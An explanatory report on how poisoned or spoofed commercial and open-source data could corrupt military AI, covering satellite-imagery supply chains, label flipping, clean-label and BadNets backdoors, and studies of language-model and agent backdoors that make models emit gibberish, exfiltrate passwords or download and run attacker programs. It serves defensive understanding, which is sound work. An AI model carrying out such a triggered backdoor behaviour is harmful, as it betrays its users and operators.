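# Data poisoning and adversarial attacks on the open-source and commercial sensor data behind military AI

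## How unclassified data reaches military AI

Armed forces use machine-learning models, programs that learn statistical patterns from examples, to find aircraft in satellite images, identify ships that behave oddly and summarise large amounts of text. Much of the data these models use is unclassified and comes from outside the armed forces, from sources such as satellite companies, broadcasts by ships and aircraft, and websites. An adversary who can alter that data can change the models' output. Data poisoning means altering the data a model learns from so that the trained model makes errors the attacker wants. Other attacks alter the data a model receives after training.

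A data poisoning attack need not involve a break-in. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, contrasts poisoning with classic cyber operations, which usually need access to a protected system, and with propaganda, which needs an audience. A poisoner may only need to leave corrupted material where a future system is likely to collect it. Whether the material reaches that system depends on the route the data takes and who handles it.

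### One image, from orbit to screen

The people who run a foreign airfield are the first to have any control over a satellite photograph of it, because they decide what stands on the tarmac when the satellite passes. The satellite's operator then decides where to point the camera, how to turn raw sensor readings into a usable picture, and what to keep. Vantor, an American operator formerly called Maxar Intelligence, has an archive that goes back to 1999 and exceeds 125 petabytes (125 million gigabytes), according to NASA's *Vantor Archive Imagery Added to Satellite Data Explorer* (2026).

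The government then buys the images. *National Security Space* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reports to the US Congress, describes this step in detail. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs US spy satellites, is the main buyer of commercial images for the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Its main contract, worth $4 billion, covers Vantor, Planet Labs and BlackSky. The NRO passes the images to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and makes maps. The NGA stores the images and gives military users access to them. The Department of Defense generally buys a licence, so the vendor can still sell the same data to other customers.

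From this point the government controls its own copy of the picture. Before the picture can serve as an ordinary training example, someone has to outline each aircraft and name its type. Poulson reported in *The next year of AI target analysis* that the NGA invited bids in September 2024 for Sequoia, a $708 million labelling programme to support NGA Maven, the agency's image-analysis software. An NGA official also spoke of sharing the labelling work with the Army, the Navy, the CIA and the NRO. Sharing saves money, but it also means that one bad label can reach several agencies' models.

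Developers next adjust the model until its output matches the labels, and testers run it on labelled images that they kept back from training. Contractors do much of this work. ECS, which has worked on Maven since 2017, claims to have validated more than 2,000 models. These tests measure agreement with the labels, so if the training and test images come from the same archive and were labelled by the same people, a fault common to both sets will not lower the score. After testing, the model runs on new images, and an analyst sees its detections on screen and can check the image and overrule them.

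The NGA also buys finished analysis, which gives the government less control. In June 2025 it ordered automated object detections from Maxar under a programme called Luno A. *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (Taylor, 2025) reports that Maxar and its partner Satellogic take the pictures, Enabled Intelligence validates the models, Striveworks supplies the AI platform, and results must arrive within hours of collection. Maxar describes the product as counts and classifications of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars, along with trends and anomalies. Companies therefore carry out every step from taking the pictures to detecting the objects, while the NGA decides what to order and whether to trust the results.

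ExecutiveBiz's *Vantor Lands NGA Luno B Contract for AI Change Detection* puts Luno A at $290 million over five years and its sister contract, Luno B, at up to $200 million. In March 2026, BlackSky announced a renewed order for AI monitoring of vehicles, aircraft and vessels, according to Defense Daily's *NGA Awards BlackSky Seven-Figure Order On Luno A Contract*. ExecutiveGov reported that NGA's deputy director said the agency increasingly buys data and analytics instead of building systems in house. The Space Force also buys finished analysis for regional commands that need a quick answer. GAO found that these reports typically arrive as PDF files. Readers can see the image and the vendor's conclusion but cannot reprocess the image to check that conclusion.

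### Four kinds of feed

A feed is a continuing supply of data from one source. Commercial imagery is the best-documented feed, and GAO gives several reasons for buying it. It fills gaps in the government's own coverage, can save development costs, and frees government satellites for the hardest or most sensitive targets. It is also unclassified, so the United States can share it with allies. In December 2024, for example, a commercial report helped US Southern Command identify possible clandestine airstrips in Ecuador. The US government passed the report to Ecuador, which investigated and disabled the strips.

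Speed is another reason to use commercial imagery. The head of SkyFi, a Texas company that resells satellite images, says government imagery can take days or weeks to declassify and distribute. He has a competing product to sell, but US Special Operations Command is reportedly testing that product, which would draw on more than 150 satellites and deliver pictures to soldiers' tablets, according to *The Pentagon Is Transforming U.S. Commercial Satellites Into Tactical Battlefield Infrastructure* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

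Ship and aircraft broadcasts cost even less. Ships announce their identity and position over a radio system called AIS, aircraft over one called ADS-B, and anyone with a suitable receiver can collect the messages. Companies combine these records with other data and sell the result. SpaceNews' *As satellite imagery evolves, its role in operations comes into view* (2026) describes a campaign in which software from the firm Starboard searched for vessels with long deployments, transfers at sea or conflicting identification, and sent cues directly to aircraft in flight. Detection time fell from days to hours. The NRO buys satellite readings of radio emissions, and Aviation Week's *NRO Awards Operational Commercial RF Contract To HawkEye 360* (2026) reported that the agency had chosen HawkEye 360 to help bring them into operational use.

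Web text and media cover things that satellites cannot photograph. Intelligence drawn from public or commercial material is called open-source intelligence (OSINT). *How Iran used data from social media, fitness apps and satellites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports, citing security experts and the US military, that Iran collected data from social media, fitness apps and advertisements to learn the routines of US bases in the Middle East, including shift changes and meal times. Iran combined this data with satellite imagery that Russia reportedly provided. The account shows that scraped data is valuable for targeting, but it does not establish that an AI model analyzed the data.

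Edge sensors are cameras, drones, radio receivers and other devices in the field that often process data on the spot. Armed forces usually own them, unlike the sources of the other feeds, but the enemy can reach the devices and stage the scenes they record. US military image recognition started with this feed. Project Maven's first product, in December 2017, recognised objects in video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, reports that it was about 80 percent accurate a week into combat trials.

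Demand for large amounts of data drives all four. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* says that decision-support systems generally work better with more data, which pushes militaries to combine secret sources with commercial and public ones. Training adds to the demand. In *CGEarthEye*, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note that two well-known labelled satellite collections hold only 132,716 and 590,326 scenes, because labelling takes specialists and a great deal of time. They therefore trained on about 15 million unlabelled images, which only a large archive can supply.

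### What the public record shows about three systems

Two US products share the name Maven. According to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025), NGA Maven analyses imagery, while Palantir's Maven Smart System brings together satellite intelligence, readiness reports from friendly units, social media posts and much else on one interface. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven Smart System with technology companies through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance says the early versions centred on commercial satellite images.

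The United States used Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The Department of Defense has since made Maven a permanent programme and moved its oversight from the NGA to the department's AI office, according to Newsbeast's *Πόλεμος με τη συμμετοχή της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, which cites Reuters. The Marine Corps has opened it to all its units, and officials say it processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*, which cites Defense News.

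Satellite images and social media posts enter Maven Smart System. These accounts don't show which images its detection models were trained on, how many of the 6 million pages come from the open web, or how much weight the software gives a social media post when it proposes a target. One can reasonably infer from the early exercises that the training images included commercial ones, but the accounts don't confirm it.

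GenAI.mil is a portal through which Department of Defense staff use commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On August 31, 2026, the department added military versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok, both accredited for controlled unclassified information, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. The department then counted 1.7 million users since launch. Less than a month later, Graham (2026) reported an official's higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The difference would mean either very fast growth or a different way of counting.

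Public data reaches GenAI.mil by two paths. According to ExecutiveGov, commercial language models are trained partly on publicly available text. Gemini also retrieves cached Google search results and bases its answers on them, to reduce invented facts. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some service members fear this default could damage the integrity of the results. This retrieval is documented for Gemini but not for the other two chatbots. The stated uses are mostly staff work such as planning, logistics and memos, with some reported analysis of drone footage, so an error would more likely enter a briefing than a weapon's guidance.

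The Chinese training set is the best documented of the three. CGEarthEye is a family of image models from Chang Guang Satellite Technology, the company that operates the Jilin-1 satellites. Yi and colleagues, most of them company employees, report training the models on images with a resolution of 0.75 metres from the company's 2023 archive. The set includes 8.06 million images of about 2 million places in China, one for each season, and 7.985 million images of places elsewhere, one for each place. (These add up to slightly more than 16 million, but the stated total is 15 million.) The models learned to produce similar internal descriptions of the same place from different crops, seasons and partly masked versions of its images. Developers can then train them for a particular task with a small labelled set. The team used 24,887 labelled images to make a detector that found about 83 percent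 of the tower cranes in a district of Shenzhen.

CGEarthEye's military use is less certain. Yi and colleagues list national security surveillance among the satellites' uses, but they tested the model on public benchmarks and on civilian tasks such as identifying cranes and buildings. Business Today, citing a CNBC investigation, reported that Chang Guang has said its technology helps compile a global database of critical military targets. Iran's Revolutionary Guards bought a former Jilin-1 satellite and used it to watch US bases. CNBC could not establish whether CGEarthEye processed the images connected with the Iranian strikes of March 2026. China's foreign ministry said reports linking the country's satellite network to the strikes were untrue.

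### Poisoning, evasion and false input

Suppose a navy runs a model that scores ships for suspicious behaviour. A smuggler could try to get one ship past it in three ways.

The adversary can poison the training data. For months before the voyage, ships working with him broadcast the same odd pattern of loitering. The developers later take their examples of ordinary traffic from this period, so the model learns that the pattern is normal.

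A smuggler can mount an evasion attack, which leaves the trained model unchanged but alters its input so that it makes an error. The smuggler adjusts the ship's course and speed until the model's score drops below the alarm threshold.

An attacker can also supply false input. For example, a ship can broadcast a position two hundred miles from its real one. Retraining the model would not help, because it already scores the reported track correctly. Only a comparison with another source, such as a radar image of the same water, would expose the false position.

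Definitions of poisoning vary. Hershkovitz also includes corruption of the reference sources that a system consults. Under the definitions used here, a doctored web page is false input when Gemini retrieves it while answering a question, and poison when a developer scrapes it into a training set.

That change of status can happen without further effort by the attacker, because operational data is kept after the operation ends. GAO reports that the Space Force's main buying unit keeps all the data it purchases from a commercial marketplace in a central store, the Unified Data Library. A Space Force data official told the auditors of concerns about training an AI agent on purchased data, since access might end with the contract. The buying unit answered that an agency with rights to the data keeps it. The NGA holds far more data. In NGA's *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Sym*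 (2025), its director said the agency stores more than 290 petabytes in Amazon's cloud. If such an archive keeps a false position report as a true record, and a developer later draws on the archive for examples of normal traffic, the next model will be trained on the false report. GAO documents the storage and the interest in reuse, but not a case of a model corrupted this way.

CGEarthEye is a harmless example of the same loop, since an operator's stored pictures became its training data. It also shows why an attacker can't rely on the loop. Yi and colleagues divided the globe into one-kilometre squares, grouped them by land cover, elevation and region, and drew a random sample from each group. Judging by the world's land area, the sample covered roughly 6 percent of the squares outside China and a fifth of those inside. A false scene at a single site outside China would therefore probably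 have missed the training set. A built-up site was perhaps more likely than average to be sampled, because the team thinned out deserts and open water. But outside China the images came from a single composite for the whole year, which could easily have left out a decoy that stood for one week. An attacker with many sites, or with a transmitter that sends messages all day, would have a better chance of reaching the training data.

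### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

Attackers' aims range from narrow to broad. An attacker may want a model to miss one type of aircraft, or to report a column of vehicles that does not exist, while otherwise working as before. Such a fault barely changes the model's overall accuracy and is hard to notice. A backdoor is narrower still, because it is a hidden rule that stays inactive until a chosen trigger appears. An attacker may instead want to make the model so unreliable that analysts stop using it. Doubt alone can achieve this. Hershkovitz points out that dormant poisoning leaves defenders unsure whether a dataset is clean.

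Attackers also vary widely in how much they know about a model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's full design and internal parameters. In a black-box attack, he has at most its outputs. Armed forces keep many of their models secret, which favours the defender, but some of the models and images they rely on are public or for sale. Yi and colleagues announced that they would release CGEarthEye's code and trained parameters, which an attacker could use to practise against any system built on them. GAO warns that commercial operators can sell to countries that may be adversaries of the United States. Such a country can therefore order images of its own decoys to see how they look from above. Sellers sometimes restrict orders, as one US company did in February 2026 for images of the Middle East, to protect American forces.

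Access does most to decide which attack is possible.

| What the attacker can reach | Immediate effect | Route into training data |
|---|---|---|
| The scene in front of a sensor | Evasion or false input in satellite images and drone video | A developer later trains on the stored images |
| An open channel, such as a ship's transmitter or a website | False tracks, or false text that a chatbot retrieves | A developer trains on stored tracks or scraped pages |
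| A supplier: image vendor, labelling firm, host of a public dataset or model | Altered images or detections delivered to the customer | Direct, before the armed forces receive the data |
| The military's own data store | Any of these effects | Direct, but only for an insider or after a break-in |

Almost any state and many smaller groups could use the routes in the first two rows. Gaining access through a supplier takes more planning, though the number of suppliers helps the attacker. The Space Force's marketplace had 319 vendors in July 2026, and most of the main buying unit's purchases there were worth less than $250,000. The company that runs the marketplace told GAO that it screens vendors for national security concerns before they join, but GAO did not examine that screening in depth.

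## How poisoned training data changes a model

The effect of false training data depends on how training works. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers in its formula, so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible on average:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta} L(D,\theta),\qquad L(D,\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The training set $D$ holds $n$ examples, each with an input $x_i$, such as an image, and a label $y_i$. The model's parameters are $\theta$, and its output on an input is $f_\theta(x_i)$. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the output is from the label, and $L$ is the average loss over the whole set. "Arg min" means the value of $\theta$ that makes this average smallest, and the trained model uses that value, $\hat\theta$. Most language models start training without human labels, because the correct answer for each stretch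 of text is whatever comes next.

Every example has the same weight in this average, whether its label is true or false. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment in which neural networks perfectly fitted training data with random labels, then failed on new data.

A simple invented example shows the same process. Suppose a program has to distinguish civilian trucks from missile launchers by length alone. Its training set contains 100 civilian trucks with a mean length of 8 metres and 100 launchers with a mean length of 12 metres. For each class, training finds the single length that gives the smallest average squared error, which is the mean. The program then sets its threshold midway between the two means, at 10 metres, and classifies anything longer as a launcher.

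### The attacker's two-level problem

An attacker who can only add data has no direct control over the parameters. He has to choose examples so that the model which fits them best is also a model that serves him. This puts one optimisation inside another:

$$D_p^{*}=\arg\max_{D_p} A\big(\hat\theta(D_p)\big),\qquad \hat\theta(D_p)=\arg\min_{\theta} L(D\cup D_p,\,\theta)$$

$D_p$ is the poison, and $D\cup D_p$ is the combined set on which the developer unknowingly trains. The right-hand part is the developer's ordinary training, which now yields a model that depends on the poison. $A$ measures how well that model serves the attacker, and $D_p^{*}$ is the poison that maximizes $A$. In Zhao and colleagues' version, $A$ is the model's error on a separate set of clean examples, so the attacker is looking for the worst possible model. In practice, the attacker can add only a limited number of examples,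 and they have to look plausible.

Suppose the attacker wants a launcher 10.2 metres long to pass as a civilian truck. He adds twenty false records of civilian trucks that are 14 metres long. The civilian mean becomes (100 × 8 + 20 × 14) / 120 = 9 metres, the threshold moves to (9 + 12) / 2 = 10.5 metres, and the launcher passes. None of the false records is close to 10.2 metres, so a check of the records most similar to this launcher would find nothing wrong. Eight false records of 14 metres would have been enough, since they would raise the threshold to about 10.22 metres. Four records of 20 metres would raise it slightly more, but someone might notice a truck that long.

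More clean data makes this attack harder. If the archive held 1,000 genuine civilian records instead of 100, the same twenty false ones would move the threshold only to about 10.06 metres, and the program would detect the launcher. To succeed, the attacker would have to add false records in proportion to the size of the archive. Later experiments on backdoors show that large neural networks do not always behave this way.

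For a large network, the attacker can't work out the best poison by hand. He can train a model on a first draft of the poison, measure $A$, change the poison slightly in the direction that raises $A$, and train again. Doing this exactly would take far too much computing, so researchers use approximations. One attack that Zhao and colleagues describe, Witches' Brew, alters training images so that they push the parameters in the same direction as training on the desired mistake would. If the developer's model is secret, the attacker has to develop the poison on a substitute model, but the attack can still work. A related attack, MetaPoison, succeeded against Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains models for its customers. Many other attacks use a simple recipe instead of this calculation.

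### General degradation and targeted errors

The simplest way for an attacker to make a model worse overall is to flip labels, for instance by marking some launchers as trucks and some trucks as launchers. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) tested this on three simple classifiers, using 8,000 small pictures of handwritten digits. With random wrong labels on 20 percent of the pictures, the accuracy of logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score over all the pixels, fell from about 90 percent to 83 percent. A random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, lost less than one percentage point. The damage from crude poisoning therefore depends a lot on the kind of model.

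The share of bad data also matters when the target is a language model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) compares pairs of language models that differ only in whether a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training text was corrupt. The corrupt text raised the models' perplexity on clean text, a measure of how badly they predict it, by a relative amount of roughly $C\varepsilon^{a}$, where $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the measurements. If the damage depended smoothly on $\varepsilon$, theory would generally predict $a = 2$, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and the amount of training. The damage still grew with the poisoned share, so an attacker who wants to degrade a model trained on a huge archive needs a huge amount of poison.

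General degradation has another drawback for the attacker, because the developer can see it in testing. A model that scores badly probably won't go into service, though the attack may still help the attacker by wasting the developer's time and computing power.

For a targeted attack, the score $A$ in the two-level formula is high when the model gives a chosen input $x_t$ the wrong label the attacker wants and its other answers stay the same. The truck attack comes close to this because it changes the program's answer only for vehicles between 10 and 10.5 metres. If two of 200 test vehicles are launchers in that range, the poison lowers accuracy by one percentage point, which a developer could easily attribute to chance.

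### Backdoors and the accuracy test

A backdoor needs an input that the model can attach a hidden rule to. The truck program receives only length, so it has no other input that could act as a trigger. An image model receives thousands of pixels or more, so a pattern in one corner of the picture can serve as the trigger.

BadNets, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the classic demonstration. As Zhao and colleagues recount, the attacker adds a small pattern to some of the training images and changes their labels to a class of the attacker's choice. During training, the model can lower its average loss by learning that the pattern always goes with that label. A deep network has enough parameters to learn this while also learning to classify the clean images correctly. The trained model then classifies ordinary images correctly but misclassifies any image that contains the pattern.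 The original tests used handwritten digits and traffic signs.

Khan and Abusaqer repeated the attack on images of digits and small pictures of clothing. They put a white three-by-three-pixel square in the corner of some training images and labelled those images as class 0. They measured the attack success rate, here the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigned to class 0. It was between 96.7 and 100 percent for every model, dataset and amount of poison. The random forest trained on 8,000 digits, 400 of them poisoned, scored 94.8 percent on clean images, within a tenth of a point of the unpoisoned version, and assigned every triggered image from other classes to class 0. The largest loss of clean accuracy in any backdoor test was 3.3 points.

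These experiments used tiny images and simple models, and the lowest share of poison was 5 percent, which is a lot. They still show why an ordinary accuracy test misses a backdoor. The test measures accuracy on normal images, which don't contain the trigger. A larger test set of the same kind would measure that accuracy more precisely but still miss the backdoor. To measure the attack success rate, the tester would have to know the trigger and put it on the images.

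The backdoor can even raise the model's test score if the test images come from the same poisoned archive as the training images. Some test images will then carry both the trigger and the false label, so the attacker's answer will be scored as correct.

### Poison that passes a label check

A human checker can catch a BadNets attack if they look at the altered examples, because an image of a 3 labeled 0 is plainly wrong. Clean-label poisoning avoids such visible errors because every altered example keeps a label that looks correct, whatever the attacker's purpose.

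Zhao and colleagues describe how one early version, feature collision, works. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and classifies the image on the basis of those features. Two images that look different to a person can have nearly the same features. The attacker starts with an ordinary image $x_b$, say of a civilian truck, and looks for a poisoned image $x_p$ that satisfies

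$$x_p=\arg\min_{x}\;\lVert h(x)-h(x_t)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert x-x_b\rVert^2$$

Here $h(x)$ is the network's list of features for image $x$, and $x_t$ is the image the attacker wants the model to misclassify, such as a photo of a particular launcher. The first term brings the poisoned image close to the launcher in the network's features. The second keeps it close to the truck in its pixels, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. A checker sees a truck and approves the label "truck". The developer then trains on the image, and the model learns to associate that region of its features with trucks. The launcher's image falls in the same region, so the model classifies it as a truck, even though the attacker never altered that image.

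The method's serious weakness is that the attacker needs the network's features, which differ from one network to another. The attack works best when the developer takes a public model and retrains only its last part. If the developer later retrains the whole network on clean data, the effect gradually wears off. A later version, Convex Polytope, surrounds the target with several poisoned images and computes them against several networks at once. According to Zhao and colleagues, it reached a 50 percent success rate against unfamiliar networks with poison in 1 percent of the training data.

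An attacker can also change only the labels. The survey describes an attack called FLIP, in which mislabelling 2 percent of a standard set of small photographs was enough to create a nearly perfect backdoor. This attack would suit someone inside a labelling contractor, while clean-label poisoning suits an attacker who can supply images but cannot control how they are labelled.

### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

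Until recently, researchers generally described the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look safe, because an attacker would have to plant hundreds of millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to poison even 0.1 percent of a training set of hundreds of billions.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, so the training text ranged from roughly 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. They also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents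 into each training set at random positions, and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by the trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. To test the backdoor, the team gave each model 300 text openings with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

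The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. With 250, the increase was above 200 by the end of training. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. The largest model saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not visibly protect it. The backdoor also took hold at about the same stage of training in models of different sizes, after they had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

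This is very different from the truck program, where every accurate record pulled the mean back towards 8 metres. A likely reason is that ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so the model learns hardly anything from them that contradicts the hidden rule.

Souly and colleagues checked the result in two other settings. In the first, they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1 and 5 percent, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The second setting was fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000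 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. Experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service showed the same pattern.

The team continued to train the German-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the attack success rate slowly fell. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had only three such cases and drew no general rule from them.

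The result has limits that matter for military use. Gibberish is among the easiest outputs to teach a model and is very easy for a reader to notice. An analyst who asks for a summary of port traffic and receives random characters temporarily loses the use of a tool but isn't deceived. A backdoor that produced a plausible but false summary might need many more examples, and Souly and colleagues leave that question open. They also didn't test whether the backdoors in their newly trained models would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model in the experiment was much smaller than today's leading ones.

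The number 250 also may not apply to image models. Souly and colleagues tested only language models, and a document of about 1,700 tokens has no obvious equivalent in a satellite archive. Researchers would have to measure the number separately for each kind of image, trigger and model.

### Harder behaviour and the role of clean data

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, though the number needed varies. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters 161 times, varying the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately. Their backdoor made the model send a user's passwords to an outsider when the date was in 2026, and they counted it as installed if it worked on at least 90 percent of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard,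 even when poison made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only at around 1,000. Chance had a large effect near the boundary, where four runs with the same data and almost the same training loss had success rates from 23 to 99.7 percent. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the one by Souly and colleagues.

In the same runs, the model often misbehaved even without the trigger when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. Only 7 of the 27 backdoors installed under those conditions stayed almost entirely inactive on ordinary requests, compared with 31 of 36 when clean examples were at least as numerous. The attacker therefore benefits from the developer's clean data, which keeps the backdoor hidden.

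Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In one experiment, they added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They trained a small image classifier on these and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The model classified patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 only 9.8 percent of the time. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set, the rate rose to 60.5 percent, while the model almost never mistook unpatched images of other digits for a 7.

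In the first training set, every image of a 0 to 4 had the label 7. The model could fit those labels by learning that the shapes meant 7, without using the patch. The clean images ruled that out, because the patch was now the only difference between a 3 labelled "7" and a 3 labelled "3". The model therefore learned to use the patch.

Clarke and colleagues saw the same effect in language models, including one poisoned to answer in German after a trigger name. The model never did so when trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone, but did so 72 percent of the time when 100,000 clean examples were added. The clean examples had to closely resemble the poisoned ones, and a minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary. The experiments deliberately used poison that does little alone, so they don't show that clean data always helps an attacker. But an attacker who poisons a few pictures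 in a large archive would usually get the contrast without adding clean pictures, since the archive already holds many of the same kind of object. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could also wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

### Backdoors in agents

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), a study of agents, fills one of the gaps that Souly and colleagues left. Agents are language models that act, for example by running commands on a computer. The team poisoned only the first stage of training, which uses web text. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The later stages taught the models to follow instructions, prefer safe answers and complete computer tasks. The backdoor was an order to download and run a program that the attacker controls.

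When 0.1 percent of the training data was poisoned, the backdoor survived all the later stages of training. The most successful trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's request without any action by the attacker. With this trigger, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of the test requests, the middle one for 51.9 percent and the smallest for 13.1 percent. The rate for a single attempt is lower. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols in text that the agent reads, the largest model reached only 10.5 percent.

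The form of the poison made a large difference. Some documents showed example conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, while others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. The prose version gave the 92.7 percent, and the example conversations gave 3.2 percent. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose teaches the model a supposed fact, which later training never corrects, while the conversations teach a habit that later training overwrites. The experiment does not establish this explanation. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on standard tests, averaging 58.5 percent against 58.3 percent at the largest size after the first stage.

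The study gives less support to the idea that a few hundred documents are enough to make a model take a harmful action. The 0.1 percent dose corresponds to about half a million documents. When the team cut it to 2,500 documents and used the rare string as the trigger, the largest model gave the command for 1.4 percent of the test requests. That figure comes from a single run, and a run with twenty times as much poison gave only 0.8 percent, so neither figure is precise. The 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that were enough to produce gibberish in the models of Souly and colleagues. A similar amount of poison had a much weaker effect when the behaviour was more complicated and the model went through full training. A rate of 1.4 percent might still be useful to an attacker who can reach thousands of users, but not to one who needs a particular report to come out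 wrong on a particular day.

### How long a backdoor lasts

Armed forces often adapt a model that someone else has trained, and their own training on clean data may not remove the effects of earlier poisoning. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, clean training mostly failed to remove them. The file-path trigger's success rate was 92.0 percent after the first clean stage and 92.7 percent after the last.

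Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that backdoors eroded much more. In their scenario, the attacker supplies a finished model with a backdoor that works every time. The developer then fine-tunes the model on clean programming examples and afterwards applies reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. Zhan and colleagues also tested a hardened version, which the attacker trains further before release so that clean training disturbs the backdoor less.

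| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor after reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor after fine-tuning | Hardened backdoor after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so one percentage point is one case. Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the reduction in poisoned behavior, and reinforcement learning did not remove what remained. The largest model was the most vulnerable in the experiments by Hu and colleagues but not in these, so it is too early to state a general rule about size.

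There is some evidence that backdoors can survive clean training in models that use images as well. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tests a robot controller that works from camera pictures and written instructions, with a backdoor planted by poisoning 1 percent of its training data. The attack success rate fell from 86.4 to 77.4 percent after 1,000 steps of clean training, and to 73.4 percent after 5,000. The longer training also lowered the robot's success rate at its normal tasks from 95.2 to 90.2 percent.

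A developer might instead discard the suspect model and train a new one on clean images. This can fail if the developer trains the new model on the old model's answers, a common way to save labelling work. Most backdoors don't pass to the new model this way, because clean images rarely activate the part of the old model that responds to the trigger. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) describes an exception in image classifiers. The attacker changes only labels and ties the backdoor to features that the model also uses for ordinary pictures. The old model's answers on clean images then contain enough information about the backdoor for the new model to learn it.

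## Satellite imagery: archives, labels and pretrained models

A satellite image passes through several organisations before a model learns from it, and an attacker could poison the data at any of them. He could alter images at the company that sells them, tamper with a public collection of labelled images, or mislabel objects while working for a contractor. He could also plant a backdoor in a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on a large set of images, and wait for a military developer to download it. Altering a company's archive or a contractor's labels takes an insider or a break-in, but anyone can publish a dataset or a model.

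### The vendor's processing and archive

The operator turns raw sensor readings into a picture by correcting for differences in the sensor's sensitivity (calibration), lining the picture up with a map and adjusting its colours, then stores it in an archive. An employee with the right permissions, or an intruder using that employee's account, could alter the picture during any of these steps or later in the archive.

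The Aerospace Corporation's *Modify On-Board Values* (2022, last revised March 2026), an entry in a catalogue of threats to space systems, lists archives, labels, simulated scenes and calibration files as possible targets. A calibration file is useful to an attacker because one false value affects every image that the operator corrects with it. The entry also describes how a poisoned model could reach a satellite, if engineers train it on the corrupted data and then upload it as a routine update.

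The Aerospace Corporation recommends that developers control who can change training data, look for images that differ statistically from the rest, and have people examine the suspicious ones. It also recommends testing the model repeatedly and keeping trusted copies of older data and models, because removing poisoned data after training may not correct every fault. The entry doesn't show which vendors follow this advice or describe any attack on an image archive.

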